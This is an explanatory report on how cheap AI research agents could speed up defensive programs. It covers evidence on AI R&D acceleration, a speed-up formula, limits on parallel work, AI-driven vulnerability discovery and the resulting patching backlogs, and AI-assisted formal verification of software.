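# Defensive research programs that would gain most from cheap automated research

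## What automated research is, and when it speeds up a defense

Defensive research is the search for ways to protect a society, such as repairing software, keeping AI systems under control, spotting epidemics early, making vaccines, and keeping water and electricity flowing. These projects need materials, laboratory time, construction and official approvals. They also need research labor, which is the skilled thinking, coding, analysis and writing that only people could do until recently. In automated research, much of that labor is done by AI agents, programs in which an AI model proposes ideas, runs experiments, or writes code and proofs with little human direction.

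How much a defense gains from automated research depends on its bottleneck, the input or step that sets the pace of the whole project. Cheap agents can produce the result much sooner if the bottleneck is a shortage of skilled people, but they can do little to speed up a project that mostly waits for trial results, deliveries or permits.

### What research agents can do, and what they cost

The best evidence so far comes from AI research, because AI companies used their agents on their own problems first. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks from August to October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice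 as Fast* (2026), the study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews and a review of internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate uses an Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025 that score has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analysis choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gives 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also reports METR's tentative view that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders are least able to check the 80%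 figure. Anthropic had the right to redact the assessment and removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

Success on single tasks is less consistent. By September 2026 OpenAI had built what it calls an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) gives the success rates from a second OpenAI post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026. Agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They handled 79% of checks on training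 runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of a model after its training.

Newer models also shorten the human part of the work. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours to make the same script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a 1.8-fold speedup. Both groups used AI, so the speedup over working without it could be larger.

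Some of the unevenness comes from how easily a machine can grade the work. An automatic check is a test, score or proof checker that separates good results from bad without human judgment. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earned a good grade and works best when grading is quick and clear. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, extended METR's tests to longer and more open-ended tasks. In those tests, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models asked to design new evaluations produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR rates the newer Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while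 models were clearly below the bar a year ago.

Results on ordinary office research are similar. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of task that models handle inside OpenAI and Google with the length extrapolated from benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. People planning a defensive program can hope for close to benchmark performance if its tasks are clean and gradable, but they should plan for much less if the work is full of judgment calls.

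Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users of coding agents among AI researchers run up as much as $23,000 a day in computing costs. Over 250 working days, that would be nearly $6 million for one person. A leading AI company can afford this, but a volunteer software project or a county health department cannot.

### Restricted, commercial and open-weight models

What a defender pays, and whether the defender may use a model at all, depends on how its developer releases it.

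A restricted model is one that the developer keeps for its own staff or for chosen outside organizations. These models tend to be the strongest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration at Anthropic becomes hard to deny only when one counts the company's internal models as well as its public ones. A result from a restricted model is therefore good evidence of what AI can do, but weaker evidence of what a hospital or water utility could do with it this year.

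Paying customers can use a commercial model, such as Claude Fable 5, but its developer sets the price, can withdraw the model, and can block whole classes of requests. Blocks on hacking or dangerous biology are sensible precautions, but they can also stop people who need to reproduce an attack to defend against it.

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters are public, so anyone can download and run it. Such models trail the best commercial ones by some months, but users pay only for hardware and electricity, or rent the model from one of several hosting companies, which compete on price because they all offer the same thing. A utility can run the model inside its own network without sending plant diagrams to an outside company. Defenders can also fine-tune it by training it further on examples from their own field. In *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*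 (2025), a set of interviews by Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, one AI researcher said that fine-tuning takes quite a small fraction of computing power and is limited more by talent. If so, cheap research labor would let many small defenders have specialized models that only large companies could build before. Attackers can download the same models, though, and running thousands of agents still takes a lot of hardware.

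### How much faster a whole project goes

Suppose research labor fills a share f of a project's elapsed time, and agents make that labor s times faster while everything else takes as long as before. The labor now needs f/s of the original time and the rest still needs 1 − f. The project as a whole speeds up by

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer engineers call this expression Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a whole program runs when only part of it is sped up.

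If a ten-month project includes eight months of research labor, f is 0.8. Making that labor ten times faster cuts it to 0.8 months. The other two months don't change, so the project takes 2.8 months, a speed-up of about 3.6 times. If the project instead has two months of labor and eight of waiting, f is 0.2, and the same change shortens it only to 8.2 months, a speed-up of about 1.2 times.

As s grows without limit, f/s approaches zero and the speed-up approaches its maximum, 1/(1 − f). Infinitely fast labor would make the labor-heavy project five times faster and the other only 1.25 times faster.

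| Share of elapsed time that is research labor (f) | Labor 2 times faster | Labor 10 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

Further gains also save much less time. After the tenfold gain, the labor-heavy project takes 2.8 months, two of which are spent waiting, so another tenfold gain would save only about three weeks.

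The share f has to be a share of calendar time, because person-hours and budgets can mislead. If analysts write their report while a year-long trial is running, faster analysts may save no time, however many of them there are. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, gives the example of the physicists at Los Alamos, who would not have built an atomic bomb in half the time if they had thought twice as fast.

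In AI research, doubling the pace of progress may take roughly ten times the labor. This estimate comes from *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), which works backward from METR's doubling. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. AI capability improves through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If only the algorithms are speeding up, they must improve perhaps two to three times faster for the overall pace to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally and models progress as proportional to the square root of each, so a two- to threefold gain from labor alone needs four to nine times the labor. Discoveries also get harder as the easier ones are made, which raises her estimate to roughly ten times. She calls this very uncertain, though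 Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

The formula treats waiting time as fixed, whereas in Cotra's model extra labor can partly make up for scarce computing power, so there is no ceiling on the speedup. Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, faced the same question when interpreting Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, Kwa concluded, coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree. Commenters on Kwa's post calculated that code output could at most double if research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions and the other work used to take half the time. An eightfold rise means that one of those assumptions is wrong. Perhaps some of the new code is worth little,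 or perhaps researchers have learned to use code in place of other work. Where a defensive program can make that substitution, for instance by using simulations to cut the number of physical trials, the formula understates its gain.

### Why many agents do not add up

A thousand agents do not make s equal to a thousand. Trammell (2026) explains why in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Doubling every input to a bakery yields at least twice the bread, because a second bakery can do what the first one does. But a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, because one copy of an idea is enough for everybody. Extra researchers help only to the extent that they can divide the problem into different useful pieces, work on them at the same time, and combine the results.

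Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it, test it, and repeat the process, probably several times. He calls the means of splitting up such work "parallelization technology." Examples include an accurate simulator of the production line, which would let engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. The tools available at any given time limit how much research effort a project can absorb.

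AI agents should be easier to coordinate than people. A new agent starts with the same knowledge as the others and can read all their logs without months of onboarding. But copies of one model share its blind spots. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have moved faster with one Einstein and one Bohr than with a hundred copies of Einstein. He still expects automation to speed up innovation greatly in many fields, but says researchers have barely begun to measure where the limit lies. One test he proposes is to give ever larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period and see when the extra agents mostly duplicate work.

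Computing power can also limit experiments, apart from the cost of running the agents. Each step in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't make any single run much shorter. In March 2024, interviewers for Forethought asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that each employee had 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times faster than a person, which would provide 900 times the mental labor. The researchers guessed that AI progress would go 2 to 20 times faster, and most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. The sample was small and drawn from the interviewers' own contacts, and the researchers stressed how unsure they were.

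Their reasoning about experiment size applies to defenses better than their numbers do. In a small experiment, most of the work is writing the code, so cheap labor helps a lot. In a large one, most of the time goes to running it on the machines, so cheap labor helps less. Researchers can sometimes replace one large experiment with many small ones, but small tests mislead when a method works only at scale. One interviewee added that fields such as robotics and protein folding need data from the physical world, which would arrive extremely slowly compared with the amount of thinking available, and advised using some of that thinking to build faster laboratories.

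### Getting the defense there first

Speed matters to a defender partly because someone else is working on the attack. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (March 2025) argues for deliberately speeding up AI applications that lower the risk of catastrophe, so that they arrive before the dangerous capabilities they are meant to counter. It groups the promising applications into three clusters. Epistemic tools, such as AI forecasting and fact-checking, help people see problems coming. Coordination tools help rival groups reach agreements and verify them. Risk-targeted tools address particular dangers. Most of the defensive programs people now discuss are in this last cluster: automated AI safety research, much stronger information security, and monitoring for pandemic pathogens.

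Forethought lists four ways to bring such a tool forward:

- Improve the data, by collecting examples of good work in the field and building scoring schemes that let models train on it.
- Build better scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and organizes its work, and train existing models further for the task.
- Persuade AI companies and governments to reserve computing power for the purpose.
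- Remove obstacles that have nothing to do with AI, such as awkward interfaces, missing companion technology, or institutions that are not ready to adopt the result.

Defenders can mostly do these things on their own, whereas delaying a dangerous technology tends to require many parties to agree. Forethought concedes that the market will build the most profitable tools anyway, perhaps only weeks or months later than a dedicated effort would. But it argues that a few months can be enough, because when AI improves quickly, a small change in timing can reverse the order in which a threat and its remedy appear.

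The speed-up formula helps test Forethought's claim. In a hypothetical case, an attack method is twelve months away and a defense is fourteen months away. If only the defenders get research labor that is ten times faster, a defense with a labor share of 0.2 is ready after about 11.5 months, before the attack. If the attackers get the same agents and have a labor share of 0.8, the attack is ready after 3.4 months, and the gap grows from two months to eight. Cheap research for everybody favors the side that had the greater shortage of researchers. So the claim holds for some pairs of threat and remedy and fails for others, and a defender with a low labor share would do better to remove the other causes of delay.

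### Four questions for any defensive program

Whether a particular program stands to gain a lot comes down to four questions.

1. How much of the elapsed time is research labor? The answer sets the ceiling on any speed-up.
2. Can a machine check the results? Agents can try thousands of ideas overnight if a test throws out the bad ones. If experts must read every result, their reading time becomes the new bottleneck.
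3. What has to happen after the research? Clinical trials, factory construction, safety approvals and installation all run at their own pace, and a finding protects nobody until they are over.
4. Who would pay for the work, and who would put the result to use? Many defenses benefit people who will never buy them, and the organizations most exposed often have the smallest budgets.

It also matters whether a success came from a restricted, commercial or open-weight model, since that determines how many defenders could repeat it.

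In software security, the answers can differ between finding a flaw and fixing it. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, for example to read private data or take over a machine. A patch is a change to the code that removes the flaw. A maintainer, often an unpaid volunteer, reviews and releases changes to the software. Finding a vulnerability is almost entirely research labor, and many kinds can be checked automatically, because an attack on a test copy of the program either works or fails. A patch is harder to judge. A test can confirm that the old attack no longer works, but the maintainer still has to decide whether the change breaks something else, and then everyone who runs the program has to install it. An agent that finds flaws a hundred times faster doesn't speed up the maintainer's review or the installation, and it adds to the backlog for both.

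## Finding and fixing flaws in existing software

In October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language for websites and web applications, released fixes for two critical vulnerabilities. PHP is open source, so anyone may read, copy and change its code. Finding and fixing a flaw in such software usually takes seven steps: scanning the code, confirming that a suspected flaw is real, reporting it privately, writing a patch, reviewing it, releasing a new version and installing it.

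### One flaw from scan to installation

Calif, a security research firm, found a critical PHP flaw with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Another security firm, Wiz, independently found and reported that flaw and a second one. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* recounts that the maintainers and a coalition of researchers and companies then spent about two months on the response, including preparing protections before the announcement. Everyone involved had to keep the flaws secret, because an attacker who learned of them could strike before a fix existed. Kershaw (2026) reports in *This Week In Security* that the details leaked anyway and PHP had to rush its release out early. In November, another of Calif's discoveries, Java4Shell, leaked in the same way.

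Secrets like these may become harder to keep. Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, compares the episode to Dan Kaminsky's 2008 discovery of a flaw in the internet's address system, which many companies had to fix together. She expects many more joint fixes now that several AI-assisted teams are auditing the same basic code. If two firms can find a flaw within weeks of each other, an attacker may find it too.

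Scanning for flaws, confirming them and drafting patches are all now cheap. In November 2026 OpenAI described running its agents on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most servers. According to OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, the agents validated 948 flaws and generated patches for them, at a cost of $1.2 million. Each flaw would let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine, and the agents built a working attack for every one. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts the price at roughly $1,280 per flaw and notes that OpenAI had not released the model.

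The later steps still depend on other people, and in the PHP case they took about two months. Attackers can also study a released patch to learn what was wrong with the old version, so users need to install it before attackers exploit the flaw. Anthropic notes that a large fraction of real-world harm comes from vulnerabilities that are already public but patched on only some devices.

### Project Glasswing

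Anthropic has published numbers for most of these steps. In April 2026 it began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model, so they could secure important software before similar models became widely available. In the first month, the partners found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

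Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. In wolfSSL, a cryptography library used on billions of devices, the model built an attack that would let someone forge the certificates a browser uses to recognize a bank's website. The maintainers have since patched the flaw.

Anthropic passes many of the model's findings to six outside security firms, which reproduce each flaw, judge its severity and write a report for the maintainers. By May 22 the firms had reviewed 1,900 findings and confirmed 90.8% of them, according to the first version of Anthropic's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The model was worse at judging severity, which matters to maintainers deciding what to fix first. Of the 1,752 reviewed findings it had rated high or critical, 90.6% were real flaws, but only 62.4% were in fact high or critical.

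Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, pointed other developers to the dashboard the next day. It listed 1,596 flaws reported in 281 projects, of which the maintainers had patched 97. Outside firms had not checked most of the reports. Anthropic had sent 1,129 of them directly to the maintainers, at their request.

The latest figures, from November 2, include findings from all Claude models (Anthropic, 2026), whereas the May count covered only Mythos Preview.

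| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed on review | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects receiving reports | 281 | 680 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Findings also wait in a queue before they reach the maintainers' own. Of the 6,009 confirmed findings, only 1,862 had gone to maintainers by the reviewed route. Some of the rest are duplicates or flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, but Anthropic says it and its partners have confirmed many real bugs they have not had the capacity to report. At least 28,000 candidates had been neither reviewed by outsiders nor reported directly.

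### How fast the backlog grows

In the little over 23 weeks between the two dates, Anthropic's count of reported flaws rose by 3,491 and its count of patched flaws by 532, or about 149 reports a week against 23 patches. The backlog of unpatched flaws grew from 1,499 to 4,458. If Anthropic had stopped reporting on November 2, maintainers working at the same rate would have needed nearly four years to clear it. To keep the backlog from growing during those 23 weeks, they would have had to patch more than six times as fast.

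Patches lag behind reports, so part of the gap is delay. Finders customarily give maintainers 90 days before publishing details, and many of the autumn reports were newer than that. But the May reports were all more than five months old by November. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws from that first batch, they would cover only 39% of it.

There is also no sign that patching has sped up. The dashboard listed 421 patches in late August. Maintainers patched about 24 flaws a week from May to late August, and about 21 a week from then until November.

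These sums are rough. Anthropic learns of some patches only by looking for them, so it probably misses a few. It also removed duplicates from the November totals, which makes the growth in reports look smaller than it was if the May total contained duplicates. Adding the other Claude models makes the growth look larger. None of these effects seems large enough to close a gap of more than six to one.

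### Doubts about the findings

How serious a backlog of reports is depends on the flaws in it. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), who works at the vulnerability data seller VulnCheck, checked Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger lists each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. About five months into the project, he counted 202 fixed findings, 245 withdrawn and 2 duplicates. He doubted the 91.4% confirmation rate that Anthropic then gave, because more findings were withdrawn or duplicate than fixed. He also could not reconcile the 202 fixes in the ledger with the 421 on the dashboard.

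Severity ratings were another problem. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers called 51.3% high or critical. In 18 cases, the maintainers had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. VulnCheck had already noted one such case in June, in which the security company AISLE found and fixed an OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it. The longer a finding waits in Anthropic's queue, the more likely it is that someone else will fix the flaw first.

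Anthropic's definitions explain some of this. In Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), "withdrawn" covers findings that Anthropic retracted, findings that repeated a known issue, and entries whose details somebody edited, because an edit creates a new entry. The 245 withdrawals are therefore not all false alarms. The confirmation rate counts duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix, and Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure. But Garrity was right to be suspicious of the bookkeeping, since Anthropic lowered three of its totals in November after discovering that many of the flaws it had reported duplicated its other findings.

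Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the file-transfer tool curl, got worse results than the confirmation rate would suggest. By Garrity's account, Mythos produced five findings for curl, of which three were false positives, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a vulnerability. Five findings from one project are too few to establish a rate. Still, if only one in five of Anthropic's 5,087 reports described a real vulnerability, there would be about 1,000 vulnerabilities, and the 629 patches would already cover most of them. Most of the backlog would then be reports that somebody has to read and reject. The outside firms' results make this unlikely, though the firms judge only whether a bug is real, and the maintainers decide whether it is a security threat.

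In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) objected to the lack of detail. He wrote in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched, that something about the data seemed "fishy," and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it. He also rejected the common belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do.

In its May update, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most of the reports were still within the 90-day window, some maintainers patch without announcing it, and the reports were adding to the load of people who were already overworked. The first reason is much weaker now. Anthropic says it keeps details secret because publishing them before users have installed a fix would help attackers. In the meantime, its ledger contains a hash of each finding, a short code calculated from the full description. When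 Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the code to check that the text hasn't been altered, but this gives no evidence that the finding was any good.

Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), supports part of Schneier's view. It found a real jump in Mythos's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Anthropic also accepts that many generally available models can find large numbers of vulnerabilities. This is mostly good news for defenders, because much of the scanning doesn't need a restricted model.

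### Automating the later steps

Microsoft and GitHub, its code-hosting site, have used a system called MDASH to try to send maintainers less to read. Microsoft (2026) introduced MDASH in May and tested it with a small set of customers. Some of its builders came from the team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest for programs that find and patch flaws on their own. MDASH uses separate agents to scan code, debate whether a suspected flaw is real, validate it, remove duplicates and build an attack (InfoQ, 2026). It scored 88.45% on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 real vulnerabilities.

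*Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which Microsoft and GitHub reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects. The details come from a Taiwanese news report, yam News' *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026). Microsoft's MAI Cyber model did the first scan, and GitHub's security staff removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked the findings by hand and worked out a fix for each one before anybody contacted the maintainers.

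By November 15 the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws and put 14 of the fixes into an official release. That is a much higher share than Glasswing's 629 out of 5,087, which suggests that a checked report with a proposed fix is worth the effort. The comparison somewhat overstates the pilot's advantage, because all six projects had already received money from a GitHub security fund and may have had more time to respond than most. Because 41 of the fixes were still waiting for a release, most users were no safer yet.

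The pilot also needed a lot of skilled labor. The researchers spent about two days on each project. At that pace, the same team would need more than five years to work one at a time through the 680 projects that Anthropic has contacted. A maintainer of ImageMagick, one of the six projects, said that it used to take 30 minutes to an hour to read and understand a report. At that rate, Anthropic's reports would take between 2,500 and 5,100 hours to read. That is less than a working day for the average project, so reading alone can't explain the backlog. Maintainers also have to test a fix against everything else the program does, and they receive reports from many other people.

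Microsoft also tried MDASH on the Linux kernel. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) reports 38 fixes that the kernel's maintainers had merged into the code. In a similar effort, OpenAI's Patch the Planet program placed full-time engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits with 19 open-source projects. The engineers used a specialized model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, and OpenAI reported hundreds of security issues and dozens of merged patches from the early work.

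A company that owns its code can go much further, as OpenAI did in what it calls Defense Factory. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes how more than 250 staff first worked on over 100 parts of the company's systems in a "code red" sprint, then handed the routine steps to agents one at a time. The work used OpenAI's cyber models, which outside defenders must apply to use.

The agents began by listing the company's systems and who was responsible for each. They sorted the incoming findings and identified 37% as duplicates. Next they tried to reproduce each flaw in an isolated copy of the affected service and succeeded for 19.5% of findings. Some of the others were real, but the affected services were hard to set up for testing. Of the findings the agents reproduced, only 0.81% turned out to be false positives. Agents wrote all the patches and tested them on running copies,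 and people reviewed the most important changes. OpenAI later undid 0.53% of the fixes.

A low rate of reverted fixes shows that few patches caused problems that anyone noticed, but it doesn't show how many left a flaw partly open, which is harder to detect. OpenAI also found that some fixes its engineers had merged were not yet running on all its machines. In a later version of its *Defense Factory* page, the company warns that marking a finding as complete doesn't prove that the fix has been deployed and independently verified.

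How quickly flaws get patched seems to depend more on who owns the code than on which model is used. In May, Anthropic reported that customers of Claude Security, a tool for scanning and repairing one's own code, had used Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. That is about 700 a week, roughly 30 times the rate at which open-source maintainers were patching the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. The customers' flaws may have been easier to fix, but Anthropic attributes the difference to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually have to wait for volunteers.

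Research labor probably accounts for most of the repair time at a well-staffed company, which can also test and install the fix itself. In a volunteer project, much of the elapsed time is spent waiting for one of a few trusted people to be free. Cheap agents can reduce that person's work, for instance by supplying a patch, a test that fails without it, and evidence that the rest of the program still works. But a trusted person still has to review each patch, because some of the patches agents write are incomplete, take the wrong approach or fail the project's tests, and developers reject them.

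### The load on defenders in late 2026

Glasswing is not the only source of bug reports. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (March 2026) quoted an estimate by Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation that a popular project used to get two or three a week. By that March, some were getting hundreds at once. OpenClaw, a free AI agent, lets almost anyone scan a project and submit reports automatically, and many senders could not answer maintainers' follow-up questions.

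Curl stopped paying rewards for reports in the hope of discouraging junk, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. It also left HackerOne, a commercial reporting service, but returned after a month because email and GitHub worked less well. Grant Bourzikas, the chief security officer of Cloudflare, told CyberScoop that AI tools had made it harder to sort real flaws from false ones, partly because tools asked to find flaws tend to report them even when none exist. Cloudflare had also found that Mythos had a lower false-positive rate than human testers, so the quality of the model and of the checks around it evidently makes a large difference.

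The number of reported vulnerabilities has kept rising. In November, Evans's *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* (2026) described private reporting on the site as at record scale. The total is usually measured in CVEs, entries in a public catalogue that gives each disclosed vulnerability its own identifier. Alpha-Omega, a group that funds open-source security, cites 88,601 new CVEs in 2026 up to October 29 in its guide *Handling Your First GHSA*, 125.3% more than by the same date in 2025. It expects around 100,000 for the year, though the average pace up to October would give about 107,000. TechSpot reports that Linux kernel CVEs rose from about 500 per release to more than 1,500 in version 7.2, most of them found by AI tools.

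The number of CVEs can rise without software becoming more dangerous, because a newly reported flaw already existed, and users are safer once they install a patch for it. The count also leaves out undisclosed flaws. Epoch AI examined reports from 21 established organizations, to exclude low-quality submissions, and judged that easier discovery almost certainly explains some of the increase.

Somebody must decide whether to install a fix for every CVE. By May, a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft had said its releases would keep getting larger for some time. A company's technical staff must test each batch with the programs the company depends on, then restart machines that people are using. At a power or water utility, they may have to wait for a planned shutdown.

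A rushed patch can break a working system. A series of failures between November 11 and 17, 2026 drew attention to this risk. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, November 2026) described outages at Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. In the same week, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years.

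The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage. But the US director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on patching, as the agency hurried to close flaws that AI had found. This official explanation covers only the NSA's outage and shouldn't be extended to the others, including the grounding of flights, without evidence. It also doesn't show that the NSA should have patched more slowly, since nobody can say what an attacker would have done with the flaws in the meantime. If a program were proven to have no flaws of a certain kind, its users wouldn't have to decide how quickly to patch, because there would be no such flaws to fix.

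## Proving that software is correct

Formal verification is a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do or must never do. A test shows only that the program worked on the inputs tried, whereas a proof holds for every input the specification covers, including those no attacker has thought of yet. Even a failed attempt can be useful, because proving the opposite of a specification yields a concrete case in which the code breaks it, as *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* explains.

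### A proof about one loop

For example, a function might add up the numbers in an array, which is a row of neighboring memory cells. The array a holds n numbers, at positions 0 to n − 1.

```
i = 0
total = 0
while i < n:
    total = total + a[i]
    i = i + 1
```

If the function goes past position n − 1, it reads whatever is stored next in memory, which could be a password or another user's data. A specification can forbid this by requiring that 0 ≤ i < n every time the function reads a[i].

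A proof for every possible array needs a fact that stays true however often the loop runs. Programmers call such a fact an invariant. The invariant here is that i is never negative, and the proof has three steps:

1. The invariant is true at the start, when i is 0.
2. If it is true before a pass through the loop, it is true afterwards, because each pass adds 1 to i.
3. Whenever the function reads a[i], i is in range. The invariant gives 0 ≤ i, and the loop runs only while i < n.

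Each of these claims is a proof obligation. A proof checker is a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

If the programmer had typed i ≤ n instead of i < n, step 3 would fail because i could equal n. Given five numbers, the function would read position 5, although the last number is at position 4. A test of the total would miss the error whenever that position contained zero.

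Step 2 must account for how computers store integers. They use a fixed number of bits, so adding 1 to the largest possible value can produce a negative number. That can't happen here, because i is less than n before the addition and so at most n after it. Most human readers would skip this point, but a checker rejects a proof that leaves it out, and real programs contain thousands of such details.

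The specification also leaves a lot out. A function that ignored the array and always returned zero would satisfy it, so anyone who wants the right total has to specify that separately.

### What proofs used to cost

The classic case is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program can access). Its developers completed the original proof in 2009. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines to cover 8,700 lines of C. That is 23 lines of proof and about half a day of expert work for each line of code. At the same rate, a million-line program would take about 2,300 person-years to verify.

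Research labor took up nearly all of that time because a proof needs no clinical trial, factory or permit, so f in the speed-up formula was close to 1.

A few other teams achieved similar results. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists CompCert, a C compiler proven correct, among the early landmarks. (A compiler translates the code that people write into instructions for a processor.) But most developers had little reason to pay for proofs because, as Kleppmann points out in *Prediction* (2025), users bear much of the harm from bugs.

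Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would make formal verification mainstream. Few other kinds of research have such a good automatic check on language models' mistakes. When a model writes a convincing but invalid proof, the error does little harm because the proof checker rejects it and the agent tries again.

Slides from Lean (2026), named after a widely used program for writing and checking proofs, describe an early use of AI to verify a safety component of Move, a programming language. The job took 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI. That would be a speed-up of four to five times, though nobody did the job without AI for comparison.

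### Proofs for 123 existing libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a verification startup, published proofs on a far larger scale than seL4's. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use for common jobs such as reading files.

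The project began with existing tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz service tests open-source libraries by fuzzing, or feeding them huge numbers of partly random inputs to see whether they crash. For each library, developers have written small test programs that pass a block of bytes to some part of the library. Each test program contains most of a specification because it defines where the input enters and what counts as a failure. Anthropic and Theorem changed the requirement from no failure on the inputs tried to no failure on any input.

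EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that each of 239 test programs exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. An assertion is a check that programmers add to stop the program if something supposedly impossible happens. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try them all.

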